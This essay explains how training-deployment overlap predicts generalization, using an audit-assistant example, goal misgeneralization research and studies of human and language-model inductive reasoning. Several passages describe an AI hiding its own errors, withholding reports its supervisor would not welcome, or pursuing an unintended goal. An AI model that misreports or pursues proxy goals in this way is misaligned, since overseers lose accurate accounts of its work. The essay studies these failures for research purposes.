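# Predicting how learned concepts and goals generalize from the overlap between training and deployment

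## What is being predicted, and the levels at which situations can overlap

In machine learning, generalization is how a system behaves on cases that were not in its training data. The training distribution is the range of situations that the training examples come from, along with how often each occurs. The deployment distribution is the equivalent for the situations in which people use the system. The two rarely match. For example, a developer may train a tumour detector on tissue slides from a few hospitals and then sell it to others.

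The mismatch has a simple formal description, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, use for a benchmark of ten datasets. Their data fall into domains, such as hospitals, cameras or regions of the world, and each domain $d$ has its own distribution of examples $P_d$. Training and test differ in the weight $q_d$ that each gives to each domain:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

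A new hospital is a domain that had zero weight in the training data. When the same hospitals appear in both training and deployment but in different proportions, Koh and colleagues call this subpopulation shift; others also use the term for new subgroups of a known category. Accuracy dropped under shift on all ten of their datasets, but they chose the datasets partly because it did, and their appendix lists five others in which a real shift did no appreciable harm. We can therefore predict little from knowing only that deployment differs from training; we also need to know what differs and whether the system's behaviour depends on it.

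*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) treats generalization as a forecasting problem for agents in mazes. The task is to predict, from an agent's training history, which objects it will choose in mazes unlike those it trained in. Forecasts for language models have a poor record so far. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have "repeatedly been surprised" by how these models generalize.

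### How training shapes behaviour

A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, giving a probability to every possible next piece. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, then shape its behaviour mostly by two methods.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts paired with the responses they want. For each prompt, they compute the probability the model gives to the wanted response and adjust the model's parameters slightly to raise it. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes the quantity that training minimizes as the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the correct labels, which is large when the model gives the wanted text a low probability. The dataset can be small. Hunter and colleagues used 50 demonstrations for each tendency they wanted to strengthen. The model learns to imitate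 the demonstrations, but they don't specify what it should do with a prompt unlike any of them.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses. A scoring rule, such as a person's preference or a program that checks answers, gives each response a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. If two policies (rules for choosing a response) earn the same reward on the training tasks, the reward does not favor either one, even if they behave very differently in other situations.

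In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built an example of this. They put one of two labels, A or B, in front of each multiple-choice question and fine-tuned a small model on 1,500 transcripts of two invented characters. "Alice" answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B; "Bob" does the reverse. The fine-tuned model replied as each of them about half the time. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on label A alone, rewarding correct answers, and it came to behave like Alice. On identical questions, its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to zero under label B. Barzdukas and colleagues designed the model to fail this way and do not expect natural failures to look much like it. Still, the result shows that training on one set of tasks can wipe out performance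 on another set that needs the same knowledge.

### One assistant, four deployments

Concepts, goals and traits may or may not extend to a new situation. A concept is a category that a system applies to cases, such as cow, tumour or accounting error. A goal is an outcome that the system's behaviour tends to bring about. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use the word without making any claim about inner desires. They count behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well, and the same behaviour may be consistent with several goals. A trait is a measurable tendency of a language model, such as a value, disposition or persona. Hunter and colleagues measure 24 traits, including cooperation and power-seeking, and use the term "spillover" for the change in one trait that comes from training another.

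Suppose an audit firm trains an assistant to report the errors it finds in company accounts. In every training example, a clerk at a client company has entered a figure wrongly, the assistant finds the error, and a supervisor at the audit firm wants to know about it. After deployment, new cases can resemble the training examples at two levels.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner distinguished these levels in a theory of analogy. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) defines an attribute as taking one argument, as in LARGE(x), and a relation as taking two or more, as in COLLIDE(x, y). Surface features, such as a currency sign, the word "depreciation", or the topic of the document, are attributes, and one can read them off a single part of the situation. Abstract structure consists of the relations between the parts, whatever the parts are, such as who made the error, who found it, and whether the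 person who receives the report wants it. Someone who compares an atom to the solar system means that the electron is related to the nucleus as a planet is to the sun, not that the nucleus is yellow.

Crossing the two levels gives four deployments.

| | Same structure: another person's error, and a supervisor who wants to hear of it | New structure: the assistant's own error, and a supervisor who would rather not hear of it |
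|---|---|---|
| **Same surface: company accounts** | Similar accounts, with an error made at another firm | The same accounts, with an error the assistant made itself |
| **New surface: hospital log** | A medication log, with a nurse's error | A medication log, with an error the assistant made itself |

What does success in the top left cell predict about the other three? Gentner would call the top left a literal similarity, the nurse's error an analogy, and the assistant's own error in familiar accounts a "mere appearance" match. Her term for a comparison that shares nothing, "anomaly", is too strong for the bottom right cell. That case still has a record, a mistake and a reader, so the new structure in this table is only partly new.

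An observer who goes by surface will expect the assistant to do well with its own error in the accounts and worse in the hospital, while one who goes by structure will expect the opposite. The training data cannot show which is right, because surface and structure always went together in them. Gentner (2025) notes in *Analogy* that the two often go together in ordinary life as well. Shah and colleagues point to the same danger when features stay fixed throughout training. They imagine a scheduling assistant that learned its job before the Covid-19 pandemic and keeps booking restaurant tables during it. For the audit assistant, the fixed features are that the error is always somebody else's and that the report is always welcome.

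Standard statistical vocabulary does not help much with this contrast. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of tests for language systems, classifies shifts by whether the inputs change, the correct outputs for given inputs change, or both. If the firm wants a report in every case, the nurse's error and the assistant's own error both count as a change of inputs alone, although a forecaster has quite different reasons to worry about them.

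### Failures of concept, skill and goal

If the assistant says nothing about a wrong dose in the hospital log, its concept of an error may not include wrong doses. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the standard example of a cow detector trained and tested on cows in grassy fields, which may rely on the grass and miss a cow standing on sand. Similarly, an assistant whose concept of an error is "columns that do not add up" would miss a dose that is ten times too high, because every column still adds up.

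The concept can also generalize when the skill does not. The assistant would count a tenfold dose as an error, but it cannot do the unit conversion needed to detect one. Shah and colleagues show a failure of skill in an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

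The same agent also shows how a skill can generalize when the intended goal does not. When Shah and colleagues gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner past every obstacle, collecting penalties. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means competently pursuing, in new situations, a goal that fitted the training reward but was not the intended one. It can do more damage than incompetence, since the agent heads steadily for the wrong place instead of wandering at random. In the audit case, the goals "tell the supervisor about errors" and "give the supervisor reports that are welcome" fit the training examples equally well, and would lead to different behavior only when a report is unwelcome.

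Silence alone is not enough to tell the three apart. A tester can show the assistant the entry and ask whether it is an error, which tests for the concept, and then ask it to find such entries in a full log, which tests for the skill. Shah and colleagues provisionally define skill this way: a model is capable of a task if a little tuning, or even a change of prompt, is enough to make it perform the task well. An assistant that passes both tests and still does not report the error has both the concept and the skill.

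A model that fails to use a skill it has does not necessarily have the wrong goal. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that language models often correct an error in someone else's text but miss the identical error in their own output. Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model that year, had this blind spot 41.4% of the time, and *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives an average rate of 64.5% across fourteen open-source models. Appending the word "Wait" cut the rate by 89.3%. By the criterion of Shah and colleagues, the models already had the skill, but the result does not suggest that they were hiding anything. Willingness to report errors is a separate matter, and it may also be unstable. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), a controlled study of how models report their own failures, found that reinforcement learning makes this reporting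 less stable, though it does not establish how common the problem is in deployed systems.

The right-hand column of the table therefore changes both whose error it is and whether the supervisor wants to hear about it. To find out why the assistant kept quiet, a tester has to vary these separately. If the assistant keeps quiet about its own errors even when the supervisor welcomes hearing about them, that would suggest the blind spot. If it keeps quiet about anyone's errors when the supervisor doesn't want to hear about them, that would suggest the goal.

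### Scoring a forecast

A forecast about many situations needs a score, and the usual one is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho). It compares two orderings of the same items and runs from −1, when one ordering reverses the other, through 0, when they are unrelated, to 1, when they agree completely. For $n$ items without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. Say a forecaster ranks five deployments of the audit assistant by how much they look like the training data, and the firm then measures how often the assistant reports the errors in each. The figures are invented.

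| Deployment | Forecast rank | Errors reported | Observed rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's accounts | 1 | 95% | 1 | 0 |
| Company accounts, assistant's own error | 2 | 20% | 5 | 9 |
| Tax return | 3 | 90% | 2 | 1 |
| Warehouse inventory | 4 | 80% | 3 | 1 |
| Hospital log | 5 | 70% | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/120 = 0.4. If the forecaster had ranked the assistant's own error last, ρ would have been 1. Because ρ depends only on order, it would still be 0.4 if the reporting rates were a tenth as high. It also weights every item equally, even when one is the case the firm most needs to get right. Hunter and colleagues use ρ to score their forecasts of spillover over every pair of different traits in three models.

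### Which level, and whose measure

The forecaster in this example judged overlap by surface features and lost points on one item as a result. A forecaster who judged it by structure might have lost points on the hospital log if the assistant had turned out to depend on accounting vocabulary. So one question is at which level to measure the overlap between training and deployment.

Similarity, in the sense of how close a new case is to the nearest training case, also depends on who is measuring it, because an observer and a learner may represent the cases differently. People differ from one another in this way too. *Role of Analogical Reasoning in the Induction of Problem Categories* reviews research in which experts tend to sort problems by deep structure and novices by surface features. Surface similarity also strongly affects what people recall. Gentner describes an experiment by Trench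 and Minervino in which people had to argue a point by analogy, and a popular film they had seen offered a parallel. 70% of them used the film when the new scenario resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when the scenario shared only its structure.

Psychologists who study how people extend a property from known cases to new ones, as in the similarity-coverage model, can ask their subjects how similar two things seem. For a neural network, the nearest equivalent is to examine its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) used representations of 66 values that developers want their models to hold to predict how fine-tuning a model on one value would change its behaviour on the others. Representations built from the model's activations while it applied the values predicted these changes significantly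 better than representations built from written descriptions of the values. This suggests that, at least for values in language models, similarity is better measured from the model's activations than from descriptions people can read. An auditor's sense that a hospital log is nothing like a balance sheet may therefore be a poor guide to what the assistant will do with a hospital log.

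## How people extend a property from examples: similarity and coverage

Psychologists study a version of this forecasting problem in the laboratory, with people as the learners. They tell someone that robins have a certain property, then ask whether sparrows have it too, or whether all birds do. The facts they supply are the premises, the claim they ask about is the conclusion, and together these form an argument. The premises correspond to training cases and the conclusion to a case met in deployment.

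The standard account of category-based induction, as psychologists call this task, comes from Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues (1990), in *Category-based induction*. They call an argument strong to the extent that believing its premises leads a person to believe its conclusion. One of their examples goes from "grizzly bears love onions" to "all bears love onions". Researchers choose properties like loving onions or having sesamoid bones because hardly anyone has a view on which animals have them, which isolates the effect of the categories. Psychologists call such properties "blank", and some later experiments just use "property P". People reason differently about properties they understand, as the next section describes.

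An argument is either specific, meaning its conclusion is about a category on the same level as those in the premises (from robins to sparrows), or general, meaning its conclusion is about a broader category that contains them (from robins to all birds).

### The similarity-coverage model

Osherson and colleagues propose that two things make an argument strong. One is how similar the premises are to the conclusion. The other is how well the premises cover the lowest-level category that includes both them and the conclusion. For premises $P$, a specific conclusion $c$ and that shared category $K$, the model is

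$$\text{strength} = a \max_{p \in P} \text{sim}(p, c) + (1-a)\,\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} \max_{p \in P} \text{sim}(p, k)$$

The first term uses only the premise most similar to the conclusion. The second term, coverage, is the average similarity between each member of $K$ and its nearest premise. The weight $a$ lies between 0 and 1, and the theory doesn't specify its value, so researchers can fit it to the data.

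In the argument from lions and giraffes to rabbits, the lowest category that includes all three is mammals, so the second term measures how similar mammals in general are to a lion or a giraffe. When the conclusion is a whole category, the first term becomes an average over that category's members. If the premises all belong to that category, the two terms are equal, and the argument's strength is just the premises' coverage of the category.

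### Seven members on a line

To illustrate the formula, suppose a toy category has seven members, A to G, spaced one unit apart on a line, and two members at distance d have a similarity of 1 − d/6. Neighbours then have a similarity of 5/6, while A and G have a similarity of 0. If a learner finds out that three members have some property, which three would best support the conclusion that all seven have it?

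| Premises | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, D, F | 5/6 | 1 | 5/6 | 1 | 5/6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.905 |
| C, D, E | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5/6 | 4/6 | 0.857 |

Each cell gives a member's similarity to its nearest premise. The spread-out set scores higher because every member is within one step of a premise, whereas the bunched set leaves A and G two steps away. B and F alone score 0.857, so two well-placed premises do as well as three bunched ones.

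The formula's use of the maximum matters because a sum would favor the bunched set. If we added up each member's similarities to all three premises, the average total would be 1.95 for B, D and F and 2.10 for C, D and E. A sum counts closeness to the middle again for every premise, so the best possible evidence would be three copies of D, at 2.14. With the maximum, a second copy of D adds nothing, because every member already has a premise at that distance.

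B, D and F score higher on coverage, and C, D and E score higher on the sum, under any measure of similarity that falls as distance grows, not only the straight-line one.

The formula also differs from plain nearest-case similarity when the conclusion is about a single member. Suppose the question is whether D has the property, and compare the premises B and C with the premises C and G. The nearest premise in each pair is one step from D, so the two arguments are equally strong by nearest-case similarity alone. The formula also counts coverage, which is higher for C and G (0.833 against 0.738). With $a$ set at one half, the argument from C and G has a strength of 0.833, and the argument from B and C has a strength of 0.786. Although G is three steps from D, it strengthens the argument by making it more plausible that the whole category has the property.

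### What the students chose

In their first study, Osherson and colleagues asked 80 students to choose the stronger of two arguments, for one pair after another.

Students judged, by 73 to 7, that robins support a conclusion about all birds better than penguins do, which is an example of the typicality effect. In the toy category, D alone has a coverage of 0.714 and A alone only 0.5, because A is at the edge and far from most of the other members. In a related effect, people often find the argument from mouse to bat more convincing than the argument from bat to mouse, although the similarity is the same both ways. In the model, this asymmetry arises because the mouse is more typical and so gives better coverage.

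The students also found diverse examples more convincing. When asked which pair was better evidence about all mammals, 59 chose hippos and hamsters, and 21 chose hippos and rhinos. Rhinos resemble many of the same animals that hippos do, so adding them covers few other mammals.

People also find an argument stronger when its conclusion is narrower. If bluejays and falcons share a property, that supports the conclusion that all birds have it better than the conclusion that all animals do, because animals include whales and ants, which are very different from both examples. Any sensible theory should predict this effect.

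The inclusion fallacy is a harder case. By 52 to 28, the students thought that the premise about robins supported "all birds" better than it supported "ostriches". That can't be right logically, because if all birds have the property, ostriches have it too. The model reproduces this mistake. On the line, with $a$ at one half, the argument from D to all seven members has a strength of 0.714, but the argument from D to A alone has only 0.607, because D is only modestly similar to A. The model's scores therefore describe how convincing people find an argument, and one can't read them as probabilities. A forecaster who did might end up more confident that the audit assistant will report errors in every kind of record than that it will report them in one unusual kind.

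In the last effect, an additional example makes an argument weaker. The students judged "crows and peacocks have the property, so all birds do" to be a stronger argument than the same one with rabbits added, by 68 to 12. Rabbits are not birds, so adding them makes animals the lowest category that includes the premises and the conclusion, and three species cover that category badly.

One can reproduce this on the line by making A to G one of three groups of seven in a wider category, with no similarity between groups. The premises B and F give a strength of 0.857. If the middle member of the second group is added as a premise, that group has a coverage of 0.714 and the third group has none, so the average over the wider category is 0.524. The first term of the formula stays at 0.857, so with $a$ at one half the strength falls to 0.690. Psychologists call this drop non-monotonicity. When the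 added premise is inside the original category, coverage can only rise or stay level, and people usually find such arguments stronger.

### How well the model fits people

Osherson and colleagues describe 13 such effects and report that the model accounts for all of them. They also tested it quantitatively by having people rank 36 arguments with two premises and a conclusion about horses, and 45 arguments with three premises and a conclusion about all mammals. The model accounted for these results too. There is a limit to how closely any model could fit such data. In *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023) gave the 36 horse arguments to 40 new participants, who rated them one at a time. The resulting order had a rank correlation of only 0.65 with the original one.

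The similarity half of the model has the firmer support. Douven, Verheyen and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based reasoning in conceptual spaces*, had students drag the names of twenty mammals around a screen until similar animals lay close together. This gave the researchers a separate map for each student. The students then rated thirty arguments, such as how strongly it follows that zebras have property M4 if cats do. For the 58 students in the analysis, strength fell with distance on the student's own map, roughly as

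$$f(x) = 80 \times e^{-2.65x}$$

where $x$ is the distance as a fraction of the side of the screen and strength runs from 0 to 100. Two animals in the same spot would score 80, two animals a tenth of the screen apart 61, and two animals half a screen apart 21. Most of the loss therefore happens close to the known case. A larger replication, and a third study with several premises, also supported the link between distance and strength.

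The evidence for coverage is more mixed. A review by Heit (2000) lists typical premises, more premises and more diverse premises among the factors established to strengthen an inductive inference. But it adds that the evidence for children is weak on number and mixed on diversity, and that too much diversity may not help even adults. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* (Hayes, Navarro and colleagues, 2019) describes the diversity effect as robust but dependent on how people think the examples were picked.

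Han and colleagues then collected judgments from 110 people on eleven of the original effects, using mammals, birds and vehicles. Participants showed no preference for diverse premises in any of the three domains, and in two comparisons they significantly preferred the less diverse ones. This is a problem for the model, because Han and colleagues had used it to select the diversity pairs, keeping those where its two scores were furthest apart. They suspect that participants saw such a wide range of animals and vehicles that the differences within a pair looked small. Even if they are right, diversity would be a less robust guide than similarity to what people will infer.

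### The same arguments put to language models

Researchers began giving these arguments to language models around 2021. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) measured an argument's strength as the probability a model assigned to the conclusion given the premise, and used invented words such as "dax" and "feps" to keep the properties blank. Soon afterwards, *Human-like property induction is a challenge for large language models* found that GPT-3 could mimic people mainly on effects that depend on similarity.

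Han and colleagues made the most complete comparison, using GPT-3.5 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4. They built 792 pairs of arguments, 24 for each effect in each domain, and asked which argument in each pair was stronger. The table counts the domains, out of three, in which people or GPT-4 significantly preferred the argument Osherson and colleagues would expect to be stronger. "Reversed" marks a significant preference for the other argument.

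| Effect | Expected to be stronger | Expected to be weaker | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | robin, bluejay → sparrow | robin, bluejay → goose | 3 | 3 |
| Typicality | robin → bird | penguin → bird | 3 | 3 |
| Narrower conclusion | bluejay, falcon → bird | bluejay, falcon → animal | 3 | 3 |
| More premises, general | sparrow, eagle, hawk → bird | sparrow, eagle → bird | 3 | 3 |
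| More premises, specific | pig, wolf, fox → gorilla | pig, wolf → gorilla | 1 | 3 |
| Diversity, general | hippo, hamster → mammal | hippo, rhino → mammal | 0 (1 reversed) | 2 |
| Diversity, specific | lion, giraffe → rabbit | lion, tiger → rabbit | 0 (1 reversed) | 0 |
| Outside premise, general | crow, peacock → bird | crow, peacock, rabbit → bird | 3 | 2 |
| Outside premise, specific | fly → bee | fly, orangutan → bee | 2 | 0 (3 reversed) |
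| Asymmetry | mouse → bat | bat → mouse | 1 | 0 |
| Inclusion fallacy | robin → bird | robin → ostrich | 1 | 0 (1 reversed) |

GPT-3.5 showed the expected preference in only two of its 33 comparisons, and its choices depended heavily on which argument came first. GPT-4 did far better, with the clear exception of the outside premise. It rated the argument that bees have a property as stronger when told that flies and orangutans have it than when told only that flies do, and its written reasoning often relied on the idea that more examples make a stronger case. In the last row, GPT-4's reversed preference is logically correct, so not every mismatch with people is an error.

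These results slightly overstate GPT-4's ability, because Han and colleagues tried four prompts and reported the best, and the original psychology paper was probably in GPT-4's training data.

In a second experiment, Han and colleagues had 610 people rate single arguments and compared three ways of predicting the ratings: asking GPT-4 to rate the arguments, applying the similarity-coverage model to human similarity ratings, and applying it to GPT-4's own similarity ratings. For specific arguments, GPT-4's ratings predicted people's almost as well as the model using human similarities did. That model was more accurate for mammals and birds, and GPT-4 was more accurate for vehicles. For general arguments with one premise about mammals, GPT-4's ratings did not correlate with people's. Han and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made GPT-4 less likely to generalize from one animal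 to all mammals.

Applying the formula to GPT-4's similarity ratings did better than asking GPT-4 directly on three of the six sets of specific arguments and worse on two. These comparisons all use human judgment as the target. Han and colleagues did not test whether the formula predicts a language model's own inferences when given that model's similarity ratings, which one would want to know to forecast how the model generalizes.

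No published study appears to have tested all eleven effects on the frontier models of 2025 or 2026, which are far more capable than GPT-4 was. GPT-4, a 2023 system, failed with the outside premise, but newer models may not. More recent work has studied narrower questions, mostly with small open models.

### Categories, similarity and wording in newer models

The similarity-coverage model uses both a graded measure of similarity and a fixed set of categories. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tested whether language models use both. They asked four models whether a property of a category extends to a possible member, such as whether robins are "daxable" given that birds are. Strictly, the answer should depend only on whether robins are birds, but the psychologist Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people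 extend a property from birds to robins more readily than from birds to penguins, even when they agree that both are birds.

The four models behaved similarly. When Rodriguez and colleagues chose the non-members using a similarity measure built from human judgments, the models gave the right answer about membership for 79% to 85% of the pairs. They were also more likely to answer yes when similarity was higher, with a rank correlation between 0.59 and 0.68. Some of that correlation may reflect membership, since members tend to resemble their category. But similarity also explained many of the models' mistakes, both in accepting non-members and in rejecting members. By the human measure, for example, a bee is more similar to birds than a penguin is. Rodriguez and colleagues also looked for the part of the models' activations responsible for these inferences, and found category and similarity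 entangled there.

The choice of measure made a large difference. A second measure, built from how words occur in text, gave correlations of only 0.26 to 0.42 with the same models' answers. One might have expected it to correlate more strongly than the first, since language models learn from text.

How far a property is extended also depends on how the premise is worded. Osherson and colleagues used premises about all members of a category, but training data are seldom so explicit. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) repeats a developmental experiment with models that take both images and text. In the original experiment, children and adults extended a property to a new bear most readily after hearing that "all bears" have it, less readily after "bears", and least readily after "some bears". The models were first tested on recognizing the animals and interpreting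 "all" and "some". Two of the ten passed, and both showed the human order. Their internal representations also grouped "every bear" with "all bears", which suggests that the representations reflect how far each statement licenses a generalization and not just which words it contains.

### When the property arrives through training

Most of these experiments put the premise in the prompt. Developers who fine-tune a model change its parameters instead, which leaves them unsure what else has changed. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a property that a model learns in training spreads along categories in the same way.

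Sobotka and colleagues invented eight entities and arranged them in a tree with three levels of branching, so that each entity had one close sibling, two cousins and four distant relatives. All the names and properties were made-up words. They wrote sentences that attached properties to entities, with entities closer in the tree sharing more properties, but no text described the tree itself. They mixed these sentences into the ordinary training text of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The sentences accounted for about 2% to 4% of the text for 5,000 training steps.

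One further property, the probe, appeared with a single entity and never with its sibling. Other entities, outside that pair, had control properties of their own. The researchers then measured

$$\text{induction advantage} = \log p(\text{probe} \mid \text{sibling}) - \text{average} \, \log p(\text{control} \mid \text{sibling})$$

A positive value means that the sibling picked up the property of its close relative more than the properties of distant ones, and the result was positive. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, so it had come from those shared properties. After training, a standard clustering method could also recover the full tree from the activations of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which it could not do before.

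This is good evidence that similarity predicts how a trained property spreads, at least in a tidy artificial world. It doesn't test coverage, because the probe was always attached to one entity, and coverage only becomes important when there are several examples that can be spread out or bunched together.

More surprisingly, larger models showed a smaller advantage when given the same amount of training data. Sobotka and colleagues think that a larger model memorizes the separate facts quickly and so has less need to group the entities, and they did find that the larger Pythia models memorized faster. Additional ordinary training before the models saw the invented facts increased the advantage. Frontier models are much larger and have also had much more training, so it's hard to say whether their advantage would be larger or smaller.

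The models also gradually forgot the categories once the invented sentences stopped. Training on a second tree that grouped the same entities differently erased the first, and the models learned the second less well than a model that started fresh. Sobotka and colleagues prompted models that had learned one grouping with a few examples that implied another. Without further training, the models extended the new property according to the prompt. Predictions based only on similarity in the training data would be wrong in those cases.

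## When similarity misleads: relevance, causes and shared relations

The similarity-coverage model uses a single similarity score for each pair of animals, regardless of the property or the other animals in the argument. People judge similarity more flexibly. Whales are more like bears in anatomy but more like tuna in behaviour, so someone who learns a new fact about whales has to work out which resemblance matters.

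Heit and Rubinstein (1994), in *Similarity and Property Effects in Inductive Reasoning*, told people that one kind of animal had an anatomical or behavioural property and asked how probable it was that another kind had it too. People made the strongest inferences about anatomical properties when the animals had similar anatomy, and about behavioural properties when the animals behaved similarly. No single similarity score can produce this pattern. However, both kinds of similarity influenced inferences about behaviour, while only anatomical similarity influenced inferences about anatomy.

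### What experts know

People who know a lot about a subject depart further from the model. In *Knowledge and Category-Based Induction* (2005), Coley, Shafto and colleagues describe an experiment with students in Michigan and Itza' Maya in Guatemala, who live off the local plants and animals. Participants heard that two pairs of local mammals had different new diseases, and chose the disease more likely to affect all the mammals in the area. The students picked the more diverse pair's disease 96% of the time, and the Maya 38%. A typical Maya explanation was that two similar species live in different habitats, so they would spread a disease widely.

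In another experiment, commercial fishermen and students learned that two sea creatures shared either "a property called theta" or "a disease called theta". The students extended both to similar creatures. The fishermen did the same with the property, but for the disease they reasoned from the food chain, extending it to species that eat the infected ones but not to species the infected ones eat.

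Experts still use similarity some of the time. When musicians had plenty of time to judge arguments about composers, they rated the arguments that similarity favours at 4.18 out of 7 and the others at 3.53, but the difference was not reliable. Under time pressure the ratings were 4.24 and 3.02, a reliable difference. Each condition had only about a dozen musicians, so similarity may still have had a smaller effect when they had plenty of time. Even so, the pattern suggests that people fall back on similarity when they have no time to think of anything better.

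### When the premises share an obvious reason

Medin, Coley and colleagues, in *A Relevance Theory of Induction* (2003), tried to predict such departures. They propose that people assume the premises were chosen for a reason and try to work out what it is. If skunks have property X and the question is whether zebras do too, people would guess that X has to do with stripes. If the question is about onions, they would guess that it has to do with smell.

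To test this, they had 204 students in the United States, Australia and Belgium rate arguments from 1 (weak) to 9 (strong). They chose links that students would know, such as what eats what. The table gives one of the clearer examples of each effect, then the average for all arguments of that type.

| What should matter | Expected to be stronger | Expected to be weaker | Ratings in this example | Average ratings |
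|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premises share a striking trait | skunks, deer → animals | skunks, stink bugs → animals | 5.82, 3.68 | 4.70, 4.37 |
| One premise eats the other | sparrows, dogs → living things | sparrows, seeds → living things | 5.88, 3.65 | 4.10, 3.89 |
| Direction of the cause | flowers → bees | bees → flowers | 5.83, 4.50 | 4.69, 4.12 |
| More premises of one kind | brown bears → buffalo | brown, polar and grizzly bears → buffalo | 5.57, 4.83 | 5.17, 4.63 |
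| A missing link in the conclusion | grain → mice and hawks | grain → hawks | 5.06, 3.80 | 4.25, 3.65 |

All five average differences were statistically significant, but much smaller than the best examples suggest. The judgment in the last row is a logical error, because mice and hawks can't be more likely to both have the property than hawks are to have it. Mentioning the mice apparently helps people see how something could get from grain to hawks.

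The first two rows are exceptions to the diversity effect. Skunks and stink bugs are very different, but both stink, so a property they share may only be related to their smell.

The results did not confirm two further predictions. Medin and colleagues expected a causal link to outweigh similarity, so that bananas would support a conclusion about monkeys better than mice would. The difference was in the predicted direction but not significant. They also expected that adding a premise about mosquitoes to one about humans would weaken an argument about oaks, because mosquitoes could pass something to humans but not to trees. Students rated arguments with an added premise of this sort higher, at 4.19 against 3.79 without it. Only 20% of their explanations for these arguments mentioned the link, so most students may not have thought of it.

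In 2005, two British psychologists challenged the shared-trait exceptions to the diversity effect. They found the same pattern of argument strength as Medin and colleagues, but also had people rate how similar the animals in each pair were. People rated penguins and polar bears as more alike (4.18 out of 9) than penguins and eagles (3.18). By that measure, penguins and polar bears are the less diverse pair, so the diversity effect correctly predicts that their argument is weaker. Across thirteen arguments, premise similarity correlated with argument strength at −0.86. Medin and colleagues had checked similarity too, but with twenty research assistants told to ignore associations. When the British researchers gave people that instruction, most still thought the pairs from different branches of the animal kingdom were more alike.

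The reply preserves the diversity effect only if similarity is measured by people's own judgments rather than by closeness in the biological family tree. It also doesn't explain the causal exceptions. People agree that sparrows and seeds are less alike than sparrows and dogs, yet they still treat sparrows and seeds as weaker evidence about living things.

### Three green peppers

A fixed similarity score has a different problem when the examples are nearly identical. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) showed 22 students one or three pictures with a made-up name, such as "fep", and asked them to pick out the other feps from 24 pictures.

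After seeing one green pepper called a "fep", students usually applied the word to peppers of other colours too, but after seeing three green peppers they usually kept it for green ones. Averaged over peppers, dogs and trucks, they extended a name to 76% of the other members of the everyday category after one example, and to 16% after three examples of the same narrow kind. Three varied examples, such as peppers of different colours, raised the figure to 91%.

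The similarity-coverage model predicts no change between one green pepper and three, because further copies of an example add nothing to its score.

Repetition of the name does not explain the result either. Xu and Tenenbaum named one object three times for some three- and four-year-olds and three objects once each for others. The first group extended the name to 40% of the other members of the everyday category and the second group to 6%, so the children were keeping track of how many separate examples they had seen.

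An earlier experiment found a smaller effect of the same kind with diseases, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to names. Sanjana and Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian Models of Inductive Generalization* (2002), asked 24 people to imagine they were training as vets. People were less confident that horses could catch a disease after hearing about three chimps with it than after hearing about one. The same was true for all five animals tested.

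### First repair: weighing categories against each other

Xu and Tenenbaum explain the pepper result as a response to a suspicious coincidence. If "fep" meant any pepper, three randomly chosen feps would probably not all be green. Their model turns this reasoning into a four-step calculation.

1. List the categories that the name could refer to, arranged in a tree, such as green peppers within peppers within vegetables.
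2. Give each category a prior probability, which says how plausible it is as a meaning before any examples.
3. For each category that contains all the examples, divide the prior by the category's size once for every example. Then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. To find the probability that the name covers a new object, add up the probabilities of all the categories that contain it.

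In symbols, for a category $h$ of size $|h|$ that contains all $n$ examples $X$,

$$p(h \mid X) \propto \frac{p(h)}{|h|^{n}}$$

Suppose that there are three candidate categories, with the invented sizes and priors below.

| Category | Size | Prior | After one green pepper | After three green peppers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green peppers | 1 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Peppers | 4 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
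| Vegetables | 20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | under 0.01 |

A red pepper belongs to the second and third categories, so the probability that it is a fep falls from 0.65 to 0.10. If one of the three examples had been red, it would have ruled out "green peppers", and the probability of "peppers" would be above 0.99.

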